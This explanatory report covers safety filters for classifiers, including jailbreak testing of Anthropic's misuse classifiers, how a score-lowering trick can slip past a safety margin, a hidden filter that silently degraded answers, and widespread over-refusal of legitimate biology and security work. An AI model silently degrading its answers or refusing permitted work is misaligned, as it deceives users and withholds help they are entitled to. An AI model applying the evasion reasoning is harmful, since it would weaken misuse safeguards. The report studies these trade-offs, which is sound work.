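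Plausibility checks compare a prediction with what is physically possible. A pedestrian doesn't vanish for one video frame and then return, so a monitor can flag detections that flicker. Another method learns the usual size of objects at each position in the image and flags detections that don't fit. A second sensor can also reveal misses. If one of two cameras shows an object and the detector finds nothing in the other camera's image, the detector has probably overlooked it. These checks work best for geometry. A laser can confirm a sign is 30 metres ahead but not whether the speed limit on it is 50 or 80.

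Other filters require agreement between several frames or several models. Suppose a detector finds a real pedestrian in 90% of frames and reports one that isn't there in 5%, and its errors in different frames are independent. If the car brakes only after three detections in a row, the false alarm rate falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the system catches only 73% of pedestrians in any three frames. If one detection in three is enough, it catches 99.9%, but the false alarm rate rises to 14%. An agreement rule can therefore make a system more or less cautious, depending on which output requires agreement.

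Designers can also train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. One such model learned from driving sequences that ended with a person taking over from an automated car. Such a filter needs examples of past failures, so it may not recognise a new kind of failure.

When a filter blocks a prediction, the system needs a fallback. A self-driving car can hand control to its driver or stop, but sometimes a less specific answer is enough. For example, if the classifier can't tell a car from a truck, the system can report "vehicle".

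Findings are inconsistent about which filters work. Ferreira and colleagues note that several methods did poorly in their own earlier study after doing well in the original papers. Many studies also test only whether a filter detects unfamiliar inputs, not whether it detects errors.

### Turning wrong outputs into withheld ones

A fail-controlled classifier is a classifier combined with a filter that withholds outputs that appear wrong. The rest of the system can usually handle a missing output more easily than a wrong one. For example, a train can stop if a component no longer responds, although an aircraft in flight can't.

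Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, describe such a system by four quantities: the shares of outputs that are correct and passed on (α_w), wrong and passed on (ε_w), correct but withheld (φ_c), and wrong and withheld (φ_m). One of their results, for a classifier that detects attacks on computer networks, looks like this for 1,000 cases:

| | Classifier correct | Classifier wrong | Total |
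|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 752 (α_w) | 25 (ε_w) | 777 |
| Withheld | 125 (φ_c) | 98 (φ_m) | 223 |
| Total | 877 | 123 | 1,000 |

The filter reduced the error rate from 12.3% to 2.5% by withholding 22.3% of the outputs. Its sensitivity was about 80% (it caught 98 of the 123 errors), but its precision was only 44% (98 of the 223 outputs it withheld were wrong).

Precision determines whether the filter is worth having. Let a wrong output do harm C and let each withheld output cost r, and write φ for the share of all outputs that the filter withholds. Without the filter, the expected harm per case is (ε_w + φ_m) × C. With the filter, it is ε_w × C + φ × r. The filter therefore reduces harm only if

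φ_m / φ > r / C

In the example, the filter is worth using only if a withheld output is less than 44% as harmful as a wrong one. But this calculation treats all wrong outputs as equally harmful. A filter that withheld mostly false alarms and let the missed attacks through could have the same four totals, so a safety team should make a separate table for each kind of error.

Khokhar and colleagues compare nine designs:

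| Design | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | Uses a trust score built into the classifier |
| Watchdog timer | Withholds answers that arrive unusually early or late |
| Input processor | Withholds the answer if the input looks abnormal |
| Output processor | Withholds the answer if its probability is too low |
| Safety wrapper | Combines checks on the input, the output and sometimes the classifier's inner workings |
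| Recovery blocks | Tries several classifiers in turn and uses the first answer it trusts |
| Voting | Requires a set number of classifiers to agree |
| Weighted voting | Gives more reliable classifiers more weight |
| Stacking | Trains another classifier to decide from the outputs of the others |

Khokhar and colleagues tested all the filters except the first two. They left out the timer because its settings depend on the hardware, and the trust score because common classifiers don't have one built in. They used three image datasets and three tabular datasets, to which they added between 8% and 20% unfamiliar cases. They created these cases by altering images or by leaving some types of attack or failure out of the training data.

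No design was best everywhere, but voting let the fewest errors through overall. Only stacking increased the number of correct answers, because its final classifier learned that cases withheld by the others were usually anomalies and labelled them as such. This works only when there are two classes.

The output processor withheld every answer with a probability below 80%, but the effect of this setting varied widely between models. With logistic regression on the network data, it cut errors from 24.5% to 1.7% but withheld 62% of the answers. With a decision tree, it withheld nothing and left the error rate at 12.3%, because the tree gave every answer a probability of 100%. Checks on the output were also poor at detecting unfamiliar tabular cases. With a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, the output processor withheld at most 4% of these cases, while an input processor withheld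 between 82% and 100%.

The best result came from data on failures in a metro train. Input checks cut the error rate from 12.6% to almost zero, and more than 99% of the outputs they withheld were wrong. Most of the errors probably involved an oil leak that was absent from the classifier's training data. The best of these checks was itself a trained classifier, and the paper doesn't explain how it learned to recognise a failure that was missing from the training data, so there is little reason to expect the same success with an unforeseen fault.

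*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes SPROUT, a safety wrapper that computes nine kinds of uncertainty measure and uses a random forest to decide from them whether to withhold a classifier's answer. SPROUT was trained on the behaviour of eight classifiers on 29 datasets, then tested on four other datasets. In the best case, logistic regression misclassified 22.6% of one dataset. SPROUT withheld 22.6% of the answers and let no errors through, so almost all the answers it withheld were wrong.

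In a weaker case, with a decision tree, SPROUT cut errors from about 15% to 7%. But only 60% of the withheld answers were wrong, so the share of cases with a correct answer fell from 85.2% to 80.2%. Some of the uncertainty measures also take a long time to compute, which could rule them out for a car or a robot.

### The missing gorillas in Google Photos

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. Soon afterwards, the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. In *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas* (2023), an article in The New York Times, two former Google employees blame training data with too few photos of Black people, and say Google hadn't asked enough staff to test the feature before release.

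Google Photos still blocked the label "gorilla" in 2018, and the block had grown. Google confirmed that it also covered "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to a Wired article in the AI Incident Database. In 2023, The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. Apple's app also failed to find these primates, though a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of Gorilla Tape. Amazon's app returned many kinds of primate for "gorilla", so it didn't miss the gorillas but produced false alarms.

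The block reliably prevented that particular insult from recurring, and users lost little because most people rarely need to search for a gorilla. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while" because the harm of an error outweighed the label's benefit. The service's scale makes this a strong argument. If a billion users each have 1,000 pictures of people, an error rate of one in a billion still produces 1,000 offensive labels.

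But the block did not correct the classifier's confusion, which could show up under another label or in another product. Years later, in internal tests, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, although Google fixed this before release. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a 2020 case in which a Google service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as a "gun". Google said it had diversified its image data, but because of the block, users couldn't see whether the app had learned to tell the difference.

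Google has since added its Gemini models to Photos search but did not mention primates in the announcement. Museum of Failure's web page *Google PHOTOS* describes the block as still in place "nearly a decade later", but the page is undated, so it is weak evidence about the current version.

Google could have used a narrower filter that suppressed "gorilla" only when a face detector found a person in the picture. Users could then have found their zoo photos. But if the face detector had been trained on the same collection, with too few Black faces, it might have missed the faces in the pictures where the label was wrong.

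### Filters that fail on the same cases

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of dangerous cases, and a filter tested separately also misses 10%. If the two fail independently, 10% × 10% = 1% of dangerous cases get past both.

Now suppose that 10% of dangerous cases are hard for both, perhaps because the pictures are dark. Each component misses 82% of the hard cases and 2% of the others. Its overall miss rate is still 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 10%. But the share that both miss is

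0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.8%

| Per 1,000 dangerous cases | Independent failures | Shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses | 100 | 100 |
| Filter catches, of these | 90 | 32 |
| Both miss | 10 | 68 |

The filter has a sensitivity of 90% in its own test but catches only about a third of the cases the classifier misses. Improving its test score may not help. If the filter stopped missing any of the easy cases, its miss rate would fall from 10% to 8.2%, but the number of cases missed by both the filter and the classifier would fall by less than one in 1,000. A filter with a miss rate of 30%, but whose errors were independent of the classifier's, would leave only 30 cases per 1,000 missed by both, instead of 68.

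Khokhar and colleagues measured how often two classifiers with output checks were wrong on the same cases. Averaged over the tabular datasets, a decision tree with an output check let through errors on 10.4% of cases, and logistic regression with the same check did so on 8.4%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.9% of cases, but both were wrong on 6%. With only two classes, two wrong answers always agree, so a filter that passed any answer the two agreed on would have let all of these shared errors through.

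Different types of model can still fail on the same cases. In the image tests, two fail-controlled classifiers used different neural networks that had learned from the same pictures. One was wrong on 5.1% of cases and the other on 5.6%, and both were wrong on about 4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.3%. Some of the overlap arises because one dataset can be harder than another for every model, but that is also a shared weakness.

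A filter is more likely to add protection if it uses information that the classifier lacks. In SPROUT, the two most useful measures came from additional classifiers, some trained on different parts of the data, while the original classifier's confidence contributed little. For a camera-based detector, a laser sensor is a better check than a second network that uses the same image, because darkness doesn't affect the laser, though heavy fog can affect both the camera and the laser. The most direct test is to run the filter on cases that the classifier has missed, but at a miss rate of 10%, it takes 1,000 dangerous cases to collect 100 misses.

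### One second without emergency braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes the road as dry and lit by street lamps. The system's sensors detected her in good time, as the record published by the NTSB shows:

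| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classified her as a bicycle in its path and began to suppress braking |
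| 0.2 | 41 mph | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Gave up control as the operator took the wheel |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time its label for her changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. A consistency check might have flagged the changing labels as a sign of error.

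Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard or sudden braking. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable, since 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test vehicle, though it isn't clear how many of these followed needless braking.

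The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began and less than four metres away when it ended. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes don't respond instantly, so the car probably couldn't have stopped in time. But even with a lag of 0.3 seconds, braking at the start of the suppression would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph.

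But removing the delay alone would not have produced that braking. Uber had also capped automatic braking at about 0.7 g, and the system didn't brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe. Without the delay, the system would presumably have sounded its alert and begun to slow the car gently one second earlier.

A filter like this has to be judged by the errors it adds as well as those it removes, because counting only false alarms would overstate its benefit. Suppose the system detects 1,000 emergencies, of which 990 are false, and a one-second check rejects 95% of the false ones. The check prevents about 940 needless emergency manoeuvres but delays the response to 10 real hazards by a second. It is worthwhile only if a delayed response is less than 94 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre.

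Uber relied on the operator as the fallback during that second, but the system did not alert her when the suppression began. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars.

Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which could have served as a separate layer. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and nothing set which command the brakes would follow if the two conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

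After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's movement history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, when the car was still over 70 metres away (Fortune, 2019).

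## How do AI developers set the margin on classifiers that block dangerous requests?

Uber suppressed braking for a second because it feared false alarms. Companies that run large language models, which power chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, have just as much reason to expect false alarms, since very few users want help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Some of these companies have still set their filters to block many harmless requests. A well-documented example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, whose filters the company has adjusted several times since.

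### A cheap check before an expensive one

Developers train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get around that training with an unusual prompt, called a "jailbreak". Developers add separate classifiers as a second safeguard. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

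Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described an early system of this kind, for a narrow range of questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A language model generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused another 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced the refusals to 0.05% and the extra computing to roughly 1%.

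Much of the saving comes from checking in two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version of the model, describes the same design for requests about cybersecurity. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers Claude computes internally while it processes a text. Because Claude computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds very little computation and can screen all traffic. It passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model trained as a classifier, and the two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

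Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are dangerous. The probe catches 99 of them and also escalates 5% of the harmless ones, about 50,000. The second classifier catches 97% of the dangerous exchanges it sees and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The system blocks 96 dangerous exchanges and 500 harmless ones, so its false alarm rate is 0.05%. If running the second classifier on every exchange would add 24% to computing costs, running it on one exchange in twenty adds only 1.2%.

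The probe and the second classifier need different thresholds. A false alarm from the probe only makes the second classifier read the exchange, which the user never notices, so the probe can run at a very low threshold. A dangerous exchange that the probe misses gets through if the second classifier never sees it. The second classifier's false alarms annoy users, so the developer has to decide how many to accept.

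OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast classifier first decides whether a text has anything to do with biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model checks which category of biological threat, if any, the answer falls into. In Fable 5's first weeks, by contrast, Anthropic's system usually withheld the model's answer if the text was about biology.

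### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses "safety margin" for requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are likely benign. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
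|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in tests), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
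| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The margin covers much of the third category and some of the fourth. Anthropic intends to block the second category. For example, a security consultant with a signed contract to test a bank's defences gets no help from Fable 5, and Anthropic doesn't count that as a false alarm. Its false alarm figures therefore understate how often the filter blocks people with a legitimate purpose.

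The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose harm begins at a score of 0.5, the filter blocks anything scoring 0.2 or higher, and a user finds a trick that lowers every score by 0.2. A harmful request that would have scored 0.6 now scores 0.4, and the filter still blocks it. Without the margin, it would have passed. The trick lets through requests that would have scored between 0.2 and 0.4, but these are mostly harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A trick that lowers scores by 0.5 would get the harmful request past the filter despite the margin. Anthropic is most concerned about a "universal" jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour at once.

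Anthropic gives two reasons for the band. Misuse could be catastrophic, and classifiers make mistakes, some of which users provoke on purpose. The risk of catastrophe would justify blocking some probably harmless requests even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated. Uncertainty about the classifiers' accuracy should shrink as they improve. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse it considers missing a dangerous request than blocking a harmless one, or the score at which it blocks requests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the band would remain if the classifiers were very good.

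### The launch with a weaker substitute

Anthropic released the model in two forms on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Mythos 5, which had some of the filters removed, was available to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic's launch announcement lists three areas the classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

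Developers can justify a much wider margin if a weaker model answers flagged requests instead of the system refusing them. If missing a dangerous request does 500 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the classifier should flag any request with more than about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If an answer from Opus 4.8 spares the user four-fifths of the harm of a refusal, that threshold falls to 0.04%. This works only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task itself. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests.

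An average fallback rate under 5% can hide large differences between users. If 4% of sessions concern biology or chemistry and all of them fall back, along with 0.5% of the rest, the overall rate is about 4.5%, yet Fable never answers a biology question. Something like this seems to have happened, since Anthropic acknowledged that the model would fall back on most requests in biology and chemistry. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes trying the question "What is protein?" and says the filters are almost certainly stricter than those on any other leading model.

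Security specialists had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be detecting the topic of cybersecurity instead of distinguishing attack from defence. Anthropic listed incident response and log analysis under "benign use" a few weeks later, so at least some of the handoffs Lee described were false alarms by the company's own definition.

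Switching to a substitute model partway through a test makes the score hard to interpret, because it reflects two models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of long computing tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard and switched to Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Fable 5's system card. That rate is at least four times the session average, perhaps because long tasks give a filter more chances to fire. If steps are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.23% per step would interrupt about 21% of hundred-step tasks. The effect of length also makes it hard to compare Fable 5 with the 0.05% refusal rate of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. That rate would affect about 1% of 20-exchange sessions, still well below 5%, but the earlier classifiers covered far fewer subjects.

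The launch announcement gives no overall miss rate, but it reports that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tests in which nobody tried to evade the classifiers. One outside partner sent harmful single requests, with and without any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. More than 1,000 hours of paid bug-hunting produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Hours of searching can't be converted into a miss rate, and the results depend heavily on the searchers' skill and motivation.

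### Filters the user can't see

Fable 5 also launched with a fourth filter, for requests about developing advanced language models. When this filter was triggered, the system lowered the quality of Fable's answers without telling the user, rather than switching to Opus 4.8.

AI researchers objected at once. Understanding AI reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called any model that silently becomes less capable for some users "categorically misaligned". Others complained that the filter would hinder benchmarking and public-interest research. One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress, an objection that applies to any restriction on this subject, whether or not users can see it.

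Anthropic gave in the next evening. In a statement that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company explained that it had hidden the safeguard so it could ship quickly with very few false alarms. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower. Anthropic now called this choice "the wrong tradeoff". It said users would see when flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The change log in Anthropic's system card records the switch.

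The security argument has some force, because a patient attacker can learn from every visible block where the boundary lies and find a way around it. But honest users need the same information. A researcher who gets a poor answer from a hidden filter may conclude that the idea was bad or the model is weak, and has no reason to rephrase the question or complain. Complaints are one of the main ways developers learn about false alarms, so the claim of "very few" is hardest to check when the filter is hidden. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credited Anthropic with a quick change but thought it did not fully repair the broken trust.

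### A narrower gap and more blocked coding

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

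According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. The company classed the finding as a breach of the safety margin, not of the core that the margin protects. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on July 1. The new classifier raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

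The "over 99%" figure means the filter missed under 1% of attempts that used one technique. It doesn't measure what share of all harmful requests the filter would miss, or how well it would block a slightly different attack. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, in Anthropic's words, found both "extraordinarily strong".

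If Anthropic's account is right, the new classifier prevented little harm directly, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Meanwhile, programmers doing ordinary work lost some of the help they had been getting. Anthropic's own draft scale for rating jailbreaks would probably put the Amazon finding in the lowest class, "informational". The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first count goes into the lowest class whatever its other scores. However, a weakness that exposes only harmless material today might be a step towards one that exposes more, and a developer can avoid that risk by closing it early.

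### Fewer blocks in biology

Users kept complaining about the biology filter through July. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and describes sessions that stopped mid-task.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 7 update to the classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. The team rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised constitution. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges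 that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

By then, the substitute model for biology requests was the newer Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. So the update reduced the number of false alarms, and the better substitute probably also reduced the harm from each one.

Anthropic didn't report a miss rate with the change, only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Raising the threshold could easily achieve an 85% cut, but the classifier would then miss more dangerous requests. Retraining on better rules can reduce false alarms without increasing misses. Anthropic's account suggests that it did this, but the fallback figure alone isn't enough to confirm it. An outsider would need the share of dangerous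 biology requests that each version caught, measured on the same set.

Anthropic responded to the complaints by saying that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, and that the first filter let people in other fields use the model in the meantime. The improved filter arrived 59 days after the launch, which is consistent with that estimate. The argument is also better than it may look to a frustrated biologist, who would have had only Opus 4.8 during a delay and got the same model under the broad filter. But the comparison leaves out the sessions that broke off partway, a problem users wouldn't have had if they had started the task on an older model. It also doesn't address how long a "temporary" margin may last, and Anthropic set no date for narrowing this one.

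### Wider margin, fewer false alarms

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that the release of Fable 5.1 on September 1 could be a new playbook for AI companies, in which a better model comes with answers to customers' complaints. The release changed the cybersecurity filter, among other things. According to the system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, yet the filter raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

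A developer can widen the safety margin and still block fewer harmless requests if the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful centre is 3 above the harmless one. A threshold 2 below the harmful centre misses 2.3% of harmful requests and blocks 15.9% of harmless ones. If a better classifier moves the centres 4 apart, the developer can widen the margin by setting the threshold 2.5 below the harmful centre. The classifier then misses 0.6% of harmful requests and blocks 6.7% of harmless ones.

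Part of the improvement came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with because they lack the source. The filter therefore no longer blocks people who check their own source code for vulnerabilities, and this didn't require a more accurate classifier.

Anthropic also tested the filter on purely defensive sessions, which a language model had picked out of a sample of cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The language model that picked them is itself a classifier, and if it tended to leave out defensive work that looks suspicious, such as the study of malware, the test would make the filter look better than it is.

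The September release has the fullest evidence on harmful requests that the classifiers miss. The classifiers reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's set of harmful cybersecurity requests, so the set can no longer show whether a later version is better or worse. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker. Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan, another outside firm, ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones. With no successes in 100 harmful questions, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, and this bound applies only to attackers no better than Gray Swan's.

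The same document has figures for a simpler way to shift the balance, which is to change the system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. With the classifiers described above turned off, Anthropic tested its models with the system prompt from its Claude.ai website and with none, on both harmful requests and harmless ones about sensitive subjects.

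| Model | Harmful requests it helped with, no prompt | Harmful requests it helped with, Claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests it refused, no prompt | Harmless requests it refused, Claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

For Fable 5.1, the prompt removed more than nine-tenths of the misses and made the model refuse about one harmless request in 300. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the model makes about seven extra refusals for each miss avoided. The true ratio is probably lower, because the harmless test questions were all on sensitive subjects and most real ones aren't. Anthropic also graded strictly, and many of the answers it counted as misses discouraged drug use but contained practical detail. With the prompt,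 Fable 5.1 does better than Sonnet 5 on both kinds of error, so a developer who can pick a better model doesn't always have to accept more of one error to reduce the other.

### Asking the model afterwards

A filter that blocks requests has to run while the user waits. A check that runs after the response can use a lower threshold for flagging, since a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't keep the reply from the user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a check at Anthropic. After each response, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude returns a verdict on whether the request was potentially harmful, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

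The check takes little compute because the system still has the model's intermediate results from the conversation in memory, so the model only has to read the instruction and write a few words. The check should also improve as models do, since the model that had the conversation makes the assessment.

With Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, it would produce 780 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only one flag in 14 would be right. No company would want to block users on that basis, but the flags may be accurate enough for sorting a review queue, especially with the priority scores.

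These rates are measured against the stronger classifier's verdicts, so a harmful conversation that both it and self-assessment missed doesn't count as a miss, and one that only self-assessment caught counts as a false alarm. The second case does happen, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had not identified. The first is harder to rule out. If a user's wording leads Claude to treat a dangerous request as ordinary, Claude may well assess the conversation as ordinary too, and the two errors would then occur together, like those of the paired classifiers in the previous section.

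### Making the margin depend on the user

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public model and Mythos for organisations that apply. Anthropic has expanded the two verification programmes that offer a way around the filter, one for life scientists and one for security specialists.

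Verifying users helps with requests that no classifier can judge from the text alone, since a penetration tester and a burglar may type the same sentence. Suppose that 1% of the people who send a certain request mean harm, and the developer blocks any request for which that share exceeds 0.2%. If verification keeps out 95% of the malicious users and none of the others, the share falls to about 0.05%, and the developer can allow the request for verified users without changing how it weighs wrongly blocking a request against wrongly allowing one. The margin still applies to everyone else, including students, hobbyists and small firms that may not qualify for verification.

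Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another option, which is to restrict the model's output. Customers receive a finished product from Mythos 5, such as a patch for a vulnerability or a security alert, but never talk to the model directly, so an attacker has far less room to steer it. Since September, a code-scanning service of this kind, running on Mythos 5.1, has been open to all Claude Enterprise customers, most of whom can't use the unfiltered model.

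## What do safety adjustments cost in medicine?

Hospitals usually find out eventually when they have missed a disease, because an untreated cancer, for example, keeps growing and the patient comes back. Medical studies can therefore count both missed cases and false alarms, although some of the data takes years to collect. A company that filters requests to a chatbot may never learn how many dangerous ones got through.

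### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Many chest X-rays show nothing that a doctor needs to act on. If software reported these on its own, radiologists would have more time for the rest, but an abnormal X-ray that the software called normal might go unnoticed. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, tested a commercial tool on the X-rays of 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the tool's output, judged 1,231 of the X-rays abnormal and 730 normal. The tool gives each X-ray a probability of being abnormal, and the team worked out how many normal ones it could clear at three very high sensitivities. Per 1,000 patients, the results are:

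| Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal X-rays reported automatically | Abnormal X-rays wrongly reported as normal | X-rays left for a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 91 | 0.6 | 908 |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 175 | 6 | 818 |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 196 | 13 | 791 |

A false alarm does little direct harm here, because it only sends a normal X-ray to a radiologist, who would read it today anyway. Raising the sensitivity from 98% to 99% adds about 3 readings of normal X-rays for each miss avoided, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds about 15. The true numbers are higher because radiologists also overlook abnormalities. The hospitals' original reports had described 158 of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays as normal, a sensitivity of 87.2%, or 81 misses per 1,000 patients.

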